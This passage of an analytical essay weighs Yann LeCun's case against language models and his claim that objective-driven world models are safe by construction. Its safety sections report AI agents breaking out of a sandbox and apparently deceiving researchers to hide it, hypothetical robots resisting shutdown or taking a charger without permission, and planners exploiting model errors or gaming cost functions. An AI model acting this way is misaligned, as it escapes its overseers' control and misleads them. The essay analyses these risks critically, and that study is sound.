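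By October 2026, LeCun was making exceptions to his case against language models. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he told an event in Seoul that next-word prediction excels at predictable sequences such as mathematics and code. According to a Korean report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He has also softened his view of how LLMs handle images. In 2024 he called the methods for adding vision to LLMs "basically hacks". *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul that LLMs capture the knowledge in text, images and video effectively but lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect.

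LeCun's conclusion is the same, but his argument is now mostly about the physical world. He was already making that argument in 2024, so he hasn't simply retreated to it. He cited Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and integrals are easy for computers, while things people do without thinking, such as picking up an object, are hard. On that view, a machine that proves theorems is impressive in the way a calculator once was. But LeCun also said in 2024 that LLMs could not really reason, which is no longer true of the systems people use.

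### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is mathematical. A language model builds on every token it has already written, so one mistake can spoil the rest. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer off course for good. If these errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or one correct answer in 23,000. Better training lowers e, but the same problem then appears in longer answers. With e = 0.0001, about 90% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, but only one in 22,000 answers of 100,000 tokens would be.

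Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. The algebra assumes that errors are independent and that the system can never recover from one.

Whether errors are independent matters a great deal. Suppose a tenth of all answers begin with a misunderstanding and have 10% of their tokens wrong, while the rest contain no errors. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of answers are correct, however long they are. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that in 2024 LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption.

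Recovering from errors matters even more. Suppose the model writes its 1,000 tokens in ten parts of 100, with the original error rate of 1% per token. Each part has a 37% chance of being correct. If a reliable checker rejects every faulty part and the model tries again, each part takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole answer takes about 2,700 tokens. If the checker could only judge complete answers, the model would need 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens.

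Mathematics has such a checker in Lean, a program that rejects a proof if any step is invalid. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof. In November, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. All of this work requires long chains of steps, which would be almost impossible at any realistic error rate if the formula held.

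The argument therefore fails for systems that can check their work. It is stronger where no good checker exists, such as in a long business plan, where an early mistake about the market can go uncorrected. But errors also accumulate in V-JEPA 2-AC, so this weakness isn't unique to language models. V-JEPA 2-AC relies on a new camera image after every action to correct its errors, much as a software agent relies on error messages.

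### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's second argument compares the data that children and language models learn from. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report on the November clip, gives his figures:

- A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100.
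- By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, which makes 115 terabytes.

A four-year-old has seen about as much data as the largest language models have read. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people learn about the world.

In 2024 LeCun put the training text at 20 terabytes and the child's visual input at about 1,000, a ratio of 50 to 1. Since then the text collections have grown, and he has cut his estimate for the optic nerves from 20 megabytes per second to 2. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* had checked the older figure and found an estimate close to the one he uses now. The child's fifty-fold lead has disappeared, but LeCun's conclusion has not changed, so it must depend on the kind of data rather than the amount.

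Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. *Highlights* suggests that the true information content of the child's visual input is probably lower by orders of magnitude. An hour spent looking at a quiet room delivers 7.2 gigabytes, nearly all of it repetition. Lex Fridman raised a related objection with LeCun in 2024, that text is already highly compressed because people have distilled what they know into words. Repetition does help with learning by prediction, since a child who sees a hundred spoons fall can learn what the falls have in common. But counting bytes does not show whether watching those falls teaches more than reading a page about gravity.

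People born blind are a more direct problem for the argument. They receive none of the 115 terabytes and still grow up with human intelligence, so visual data on that scale cannot be necessary for it. But they touch objects, hear them fall and learn what happens when they push something, so their case does not refute LeCun's broader view that intelligence needs some contact with a reality outside language.

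He told Fridman that a simulated reality could be enough. This claim is more plausible than the comparison of bytes, but it weakens the case against LLM developers, who can also train their models on video or in simulators. LeCun therefore has to argue that such training won't work with their methods.

### Planning and trained reasoning

LeCun's third argument is that an intelligent system should find answers by searching, with one part proposing solutions and another checking them. He thinks pure LLMs do not do this, and in *Dædalus* he calls generating many answers and picking the best a "very primitive form" of search.

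Developers have changed this by using reinforcement learning to reward models for reaching correct answers after working through a problem at length. Asked for a whole number x such that x³ + x = 30, a model might write that 2 gives 10, which is too low, and that 3 gives 30, which is right. It still produces one token at a time, but it checks its first attempt and uses the result to guide the second. A model can therefore search for a solution without a separate search program, although it isn't guaranteed to search well.

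The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't reason or plan. They also count against LeCun's claim in *Dædalus* that experts can train a model on the right answers to common questions, but there is always a "long tail" of others on which it produces nonsense. Nobody knew the answer to the Unique Games Conjecture, so nobody could have supplied it during training. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

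LeCun made his exception for mathematics and software in Seoul six days after OpenAI released that proof. The exception is reasonable, since a computer can check proofs and programs automatically, which allows far more practice than human marking would. But "predictable" is an odd word for mathematics, because the right next step in an unsolved problem is hard to predict even though the rules are exact. The exception could also extend to some physical tasks. A simulator can check automatically whether a robot has lifted a box, so the training that worked for proofs might work there too.

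The software results are weaker evidence that language models can predict consequences. In the Brown lecture, LeCun complained that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. A software agent can often manage without doing so, because it can run a program, see it fail and restore the previous version. This trial and error partly replaces prediction, but it is less suitable for a robot, which cannot restore a glass it has dropped and broken.

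LeCun adds that the search should take place in an abstract space rather than in words. He asked Fridman to imagine a water bottle rotated by 90 degrees, which people can do without describing it to themselves. Fridman replied that a model with a good enough internal picture of the world could produce something profound even by writing one token at a time. LeCun said this assumed that LLMs have such a picture. The Othello experiments suggest that a language model can have one for a simple game, but they do not show that it uses the picture to try out moves. LeCun's point is still persuasive for movement, because words are a clumsy way to compare slightly different paths for a robot's hand. V-JEPA 2-AC compared thousands of candidate actions without using words.

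### Noisy data and robots

LeCun's remaining argument is about real signals such as video, which are continuous, noisy and full of unpredictable detail. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026 that LLMs were "completely useless, essentially" for video or industrial sensor data. He again argues that video has too many possible next frames. In *Dædalus* he adds that cutting images into squares and treating the squares like words does not work very well.

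This is a good argument against predicting every pixel. It doesn't rule out controlling a robot with a language model, because the model can take images as input without generating any. Suppose a robot arm needs seven numbers for each movement. If a developer divides the range of each number into 256 steps, the model can choose a movement by producing seven tokens, each from a list of 256, which is much shorter than the vocabulary of English. The model doesn't necessarily predict the result of the movement, so LeCun could still object that it isn't planning.

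Two results from November 2026 test this argument. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be from about 50% to 70%. Even so, a model that was useless outside language would have scored close to zero. The 39 failures fit LeCun's milder claim in Seoul that the models' grasp of cause and effect is unreliable. A simulator also leaves out some of the noise that his argument is about.

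The other result comes from *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), in which Google DeepMind reported that a physical humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Google built the first Gemini Robotics models by training Gemini, its general model for text and images, to produce robot actions. If the new version has the same basis, "completely useless" is wrong for at least one industrial use of video. At 120 parts an hour, a 4% failure rate would mean about five failures an hour. A production line is also a favourable setting, because the same parts keep arriving in much the same way.

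Neither test used industrial sensor readings, such as those from an aircraft engine, so LeCun's claim about such data remains largely untested.

### Cars, household robots and cats

At the RAISE Summit, LeCun granted that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code. But he said there were still no domestic robots and no level-five self-driving cars, meaning cars that can drive anywhere a person could. He said machines could not do what a ten-year-old can do, "or even what a cat can do". He repeated most of this in Seoul, adding that a ten-year-old needs no training for such tasks and that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice. He made both statements before the two robot results.

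LeCun is right that a large gap remains. A robot that packs parts on a production line may not be able to clear the table in a house it has never seen. But the lack of such robots is weak evidence that language models are the cause, because no JEPA system can do these things either. V-JEPA 2-AC needed three goal pictures to move a cup across a table. Hardware, safety rules and a shortage of robot data could hold back every method. In the magazine article that 蒋 summarises, Danijar Hafner, who led Dreamer 4, says that robotics mainly lacks data, computing power and large-scale deployment, and that researchers already have the core framework.

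LeCun's examples would make a better test with some conditions. The strongest evidence against him would be a robot, controlled by a model built on an LLM, that could clear the table and load the dishwasher in an unfamiliar home about as reliably as a ten-year-old, without any training on the task. A car that learned to drive from 20 hours of practice would also count, even if its model, like a teenager, used what it had learned beforehand. A level-five car that needed millions of hours of driving data would meet his stated challenge but would not refute his point about efficient learning.

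LeCun's case would be stronger if LLM-based robots kept improving at the tasks in their training data but stayed poor at new ones, even with much more data, because that would suggest something was missing. It would be stronger still if a planner with a world model, trained on the same recordings, handled the new tasks. Testing the comparison with a cat would require a list of the particular abilities meant by "what a cat can do", since a cat can judge a jump to a narrow shelf it has never seen but can't pack car parts.

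### One system or two?

Some researchers expect the two lines of work to merge. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on robots for more than four decades. Like LeCun, he considers picking up a mug much harder than predicting a word, because it involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and its contact with the mug. But ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that he thinks some of the advances behind chatbots can help build a robot's brain.

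Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has proposed something closer to combining language models with world models. He thinks AI systems should run simulations in virtual environments to develop physical intuition before they derive a formula or write code, according to IT之家. He also says that LLMs can't replace human genius because they can't make creative leaps. The new construction in the Unique Games proof makes his claim about creative leaps harder to defend, but the case for adding simulation doesn't depend on that claim.

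World models may not be enough on their own either. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that making them larger would reproduce the richness of human thought, which includes reasoning about other people's minds. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says today's systems can't detect gaps in their own knowledge, and fears that "world model" is becoming a label for everything AI lacks. 蒋 reports that LeCun considers a world model a key part of an intelligent system but not all of it.

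The other components could include a language model. Meta's researchers have already connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to Llama, and a future system might use an LLM to understand a request and a JEPA planner to carry it out. LeCun and the LLM's developers could then disagree about whether the system showed that the LLM had not been enough or that it had been successfully extended. AMI could succeed without replacing language models if it built a component that their developers needed. Some of those developers might prefer to build it themselves, and Google DeepMind already has both a language model, Gemini, and a world model, Genie.

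## The claim that goal-driven world models are safe by construction

LeCun expects his systems to be safer than language models as well as better at physical tasks. AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe". In a 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log transcribes, LeCun said such systems should be safe "by design" rather than through fine-tuning, the method developers use for LLMs. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session, puts his position more strongly, as "safe by construction".

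LeCun calls the approach objective-driven AI. Such a system chooses actions only by searching for those that best meet its stated objectives. Some of these objectives are guardrails, which rule out plans predicted to have forbidden results.

### Three plans for putting away a knife

Developers make a language model safer mainly by training it on good examples and people's ratings. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it produces only a tendency, spread across billions of parameters, and users keep finding prompts that get around it.

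LeCun proposes building limits into the system so that it can act only to achieve the goals people set, within guardrails. He argued for this in a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. According to The Decoder, his examples of guardrails include a rule against swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

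Suppose a robot has to put a knife in a drawer while someone stands at the counter. The task cost is the number of seconds the job takes. The guardrail adds 1,000 to that cost if the world model predicts that the knife will come within 50 cm of a person.

| Plan | Predicted distance from the person | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the arm straight across | 10 cm | 2 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
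| Go round the counter | 80 cm | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait until the person leaves | Several metres | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The planner goes round the counter. If the owner changes the limit from 50 cm to one metre, going round carries a penalty of 1,005, so the robot waits. It doesn't need retraining. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, because the rule is a separate part of the system that people can read and edit.

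Suppose the model instead predicts that the person will step back before the arm arrives, leaving a gap of 60 cm, perhaps because people in the training videos usually did. The swing now has a cost of 2, so the planner chooses it. If the person stays put, the knife passes 10 cm away, even though the rule, the costs and the search all worked as intended.

A model that predicted several possible futures might avoid this mistake. If the person stayed put in 2 futures out of 100, the average cost of the swing would be 2 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 22, and the robot would go round. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel each predict only one future.

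A large enough task cost can also outweigh the penalty. If the way round were blocked and the person stayed for half an hour, waiting would cost 1,800 and the swing only 1,002. To rule out the swing, the designer would have to make the guardrail a hard constraint, so that the planner discarded every plan it predicted would break the rule. Even then, the design would guarantee only that the robot never chose a plan it predicted would break a rule.

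### Writing down the right costs

A rule against running people over needs little more than the predicted positions of the people and the robot. But the two guardrails that LeCun considers most important are submission to humans and empathy, which are much harder to write as a formula.

The most detailed criticism of this part of the design comes from Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give such systems good motives, examined the intrinsic cost, the part of the 2022 design that training cannot change. LeCun's paper suggests in a few phrases that it could reward a robot for human company and praise, and make human pain unpleasant to it. Byrnes tried to work out how an engineer would build this:

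1. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are happy, whether it has company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain.
2. A network learns to predict a weighted sum of the scores, with pain counting against the total.
3. The engineer freezes the network and makes it part of the intrinsic cost.

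Byrnes then imagines people strapped to beds on morphine and heroin drips, who constantly thank the robot for keeping the drugs flowing. With equal weights, this scene could score 10 on each of the four good questions and 0 for pain, for a total of 40. A family dinner might score 10 for interaction, 10 for company, 7 for happiness and 1 for praise, minus 1 for pain, for a total of 27.

He acknowledges that he is guessing at LeCun's intentions and that a high score for the scene doesn't mean a robot would bring it about. But a planner searches for futures that score well, so its designers need a good reason to think it won't find one like this.

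His other objection concerns drives that look harmless. LeCun's list includes a robot version of hunger, a cost that rises as the battery runs down. A capable robot that predicted its owners might not recharge it could lower this cost by persuading them to do so, or by getting access to a charger without permission. Deleting the battery term would not be enough, because a machine is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

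LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to dominate. That is a good answer to people who assume that clever machines will want power for its own sake, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on that assumption. A guardrail that required submission would address Byrnes's point directly if somebody could define it. It would have to forbid the robot to hide its off switch or to persuade its owner not to press it.

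None of this is a danger in a robot arm that plans one movement at a time. AMI's first industrial customers are more likely to have trouble because something was left out of the objective. For example, a planner that minimises an engine's fuel use within a temperature limit will allow any amount of vibration if its objective doesn't penalise vibration.

### Harms missing from the prediction

A guardrail can respond only to what the world model predicts. Some harms depend on the unpredictable details that a JEPA's encoder leaves out, such as a child's sudden movement. A guardrail against spills would often fail in the models whose embeddings of upright and tipped cups overlapped.

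Harm can also happen after the prediction ends. If the model predicts only five seconds ahead and the robot leaves the knife on the edge of the counter, the plan appears safe even if somebody knocks the knife off a minute later.

In 2022, LeCun suggested training the model to predict quantities known to matter, which would help here. A robot's model could have an output just for the distance between its tool and the nearest person. This would protect people from harms the designers thought of.

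The design might also make errors easier to find. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that such a system would be much easier to interpret, because it plans explicitly and its world model only predicts. An inspector could look at the predicted future behind the knife plan and see that the model had moved the person. The argument assumes that researchers can learn to read the model's internal states. They can read positions from LeWorldModel's states, but not always rotation.

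### A search that finds the model's mistakes

Some plans that a planner prefers are good, and others look good only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a harmful plan that the model mistakenly rates as the best. If a planner compared ten random candidates, it would have such a plan among them about 1% of the time. If it compared 9,000, it would almost certainly find one and choose it.

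*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often something similar happens in JEPA-style planners and compares it to a known weakness of image classifiers. The researchers adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks to raise a classifier's confidence, and the classifier labelled the result a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99, although it looked nothing like a cat.

In Tian and colleagues' main experiment, DINO-WM had to steer an agent through a gap in a wall in 148 simulated problems. The planner drew 300 action sequences, kept the best 30, and repeated this 30 times. The researchers tested its current plan after every round. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30. In a longer search, it fell to 28% after 60 rounds. The predicted cost kept falling during the first 30 rounds, which means the plans' scores were still improving after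 the success rate had begun to drop.

In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less.

The predictions gave little warning that a plan would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 at separating failed plans from successful ones in the wall task. No other measure based on the predictions scored above 0.63 on any task. Limiting actions to the range in the training data did not solve the problem. When a robot arm had to move a cube, the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

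The trouble with the wall came from a mistake in the data. The agent moved twice as far in the pictures as in the recorded positions, and the model learned both. Its error on held-out data looked normal, so a routine check would have missed the fault, but the fault led the planner to choose actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate rose to 82%.

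Tian and colleagues also found a fix that needs no corrected data. They trained a small network to estimate, from two consecutive predicted states, the total movement that should connect them. The planner then penalises any plan whose actions don't add up to that movement. Success rose from 39% to 76% at the wall and from 64% to 79% with the cube, while planning took at most 3.1% longer. The check didn't significantly improve results where planners had already worked well, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%.

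Replanning also helped. In a standard test that stopped each search after ten rounds and allowed a second plan, the uncorrected planner succeeded 88% of the time at the wall. But replanning works there because an agent that misses a gap can try again, whereas a robot can't undo cutting someone. *AdaJEPA* (2026) has the same limit because it updates the world model after observing each step. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) intervenes before the agent acts by having the planner choose among learned action sequences that resemble the training data. This should keep the search where the model is most reliable, but it may also exclude an unusual action needed in an emergency.

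These experiments measured failed tasks rather than injuries, and they had no guardrails. But a guardrail objective is calculated from the same predictions, so a search can exploit prediction errors to satisfy it too. In the kitchen example, a fast plan passes the guardrail only if it keeps the knife away from the person or the model wrongly predicts where the person will be.

### Costs that the system learns

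Byrnes had described much the same problem three years earlier, but in the costs. He expects both the frozen network that scores human welfare and the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost, to meet situations unlike their training data. The machine's own search makes the problem worse for both. In his example, a machine that likes watching films of happy people starts to edit films of its own. It discovers that certain odd textures get extremely good scores from the welfare network, so it plays them in a loop. People who then want to switch the film off are an obstacle to the machine's goal.

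The critic has a similar weakness. A critic trained in offices might have learned to rate brushing past people as harmless. In a hospital, it would give the same rating to brushing past a patient attached to a drip. A more inventive machine would consider plans even less like anything in the critic's training.

LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to stay fixed, which keeps it from drifting, but what it measures can still change if the encoder keeps learning. Suppose the first number in an embedding represents speed, and a guardrail forbids values above 1. After more training, the encoder might put position first and speed second, so the guardrail would limit the robot's position instead. Designers could prevent this by freezing the encoder too, or catch it by retesting every guardrail after each update.

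### LeCun's reply

LeCun gave his best recent answer at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026. 金融界's Chinese report *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) paraphrases him as acknowledging that fine-tuning cannot fully control a language model and saying that objective-driven systems should do better because they would check safety constraints before acting. He said building them would not be simple but called it an engineering problem.

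The first part of this argument is persuasive, because a check that runs before every action is useful even if the predictions are imperfect, and fine-tuning does not provide one. Developers of language-model agents can also add checks, such as a program that blocks commands to delete files, but LeCun's design checks the predicted result as well as the command.

LeCun has also worked on the problem of exploited errors. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier paper he co-wrote among those that had observed it. They also cite a newer method he helped develop, which trains a world model further on deliberately disturbed action sequences. Others have suggested ways to fix the costs. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changing the architecture itself.

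But if the work is difficult and unfinished, "safe by construction" is the wrong description. In Seoul, LeCun made his favourite comparison, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets, according to 박. Jets are safe partly because of how they are built, but also because engineers test them, regulators certify them and investigators study every crash. The comparison supports the more modest claim that explicit cost functions and predictions give engineers something definite to test.

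Byrnes agrees that a solution may exist, but he and LeCun disagree about when people need it. Byrnes compares the 2022 paper to a plan for creating a new intelligent species that covers the species' attitude to humans in a few sentences. He says such a programme should stop until its designers have solved that problem. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually in many separate fields, so that no system suddenly becomes able to dominate people. If he is right, engineers will find most failures while the problems are small enough to correct. His approach is much riskier if a system can become dangerous before its failures become obvious.

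### Rogue agents and leaky sandboxes

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that this and similar incidents were "totally preventable" and gave him "zero concerns". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

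Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in, and LeCun is right that a sandbox is ordinary security engineering. But weak containment does not explain everything the agents did. Geoffrey Hinton says that they were told to exploit a software flaw, but that they also worked together to deceive the researchers and hide what they had done. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his account and adds that some of the further break-ins OpenAI disclosed in September happened after it had introduced extra safeguards.

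The incidents also raise doubts about LeCun's proposal. A sandbox is a simpler guardrail than empathy, since it only has to block access to other computers, and a leading laboratory still got it wrong. If the agents did exactly what they were asked, that is not very reassuring, because an objective-driven system is also supposed to do exactly what its stated objectives require.

Hinton bases his fear on the same observation. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he says of today's systems. He imagines an AI with the job of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that. He warns that even a benevolent system might take control from people, because that is often the way to get things done.

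In 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby (Fortune, 2025). LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. Both men therefore want to build concern for people into AI, but Hinton doesn't trust companies to manage it alone. He wants independent evaluators to test models, as regulators test medicines, and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act.

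Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, sees autonomous action as the central threat. He told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and called for treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His non-profit, LawZero, is developing a rival design called Scientist AI. Fortune (2026) describes it as the opposite of the race to build more and more autonomous agents, and Bengio is confident that such systems can be free of hidden goals.

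Bengio's proposal to build AI with less agency is the clearest technical alternative to LeCun's approach, which keeps the agent and tries to constrain its plans. AMI could adopt some of Bengio's caution without changing its research. A world model that only predicted how an aircraft engine would respond, while an engineer chose the settings, would be much less dangerous than one that operated the engine itself. But a prediction-only model would be less useful for robots, which have to act in seconds.

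LeCun's interview drew attention because he called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded" and described effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, as "super toxic". Neither these remarks nor the fact that LeCun and Amodei run competing companies is evidence about whether a guardrail works, though the competition is a reason to check what each says about the other's technology.

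### What AMI Labs has published on safety

AMI Labs says it will work on applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". As of June 2026, its home page contained no safety policy or evaluation, and no description of the promised guardrails.

The usual planning method for JEPA models has no guardrail either. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* gives its cost as

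‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final embedding, ẑ_T, and the embedding of the goal, z_g. In the kitchen, swinging the knife past the person and carrying it round the counter can both end with the knife in the drawer, so this formula could give both plans the same cost.
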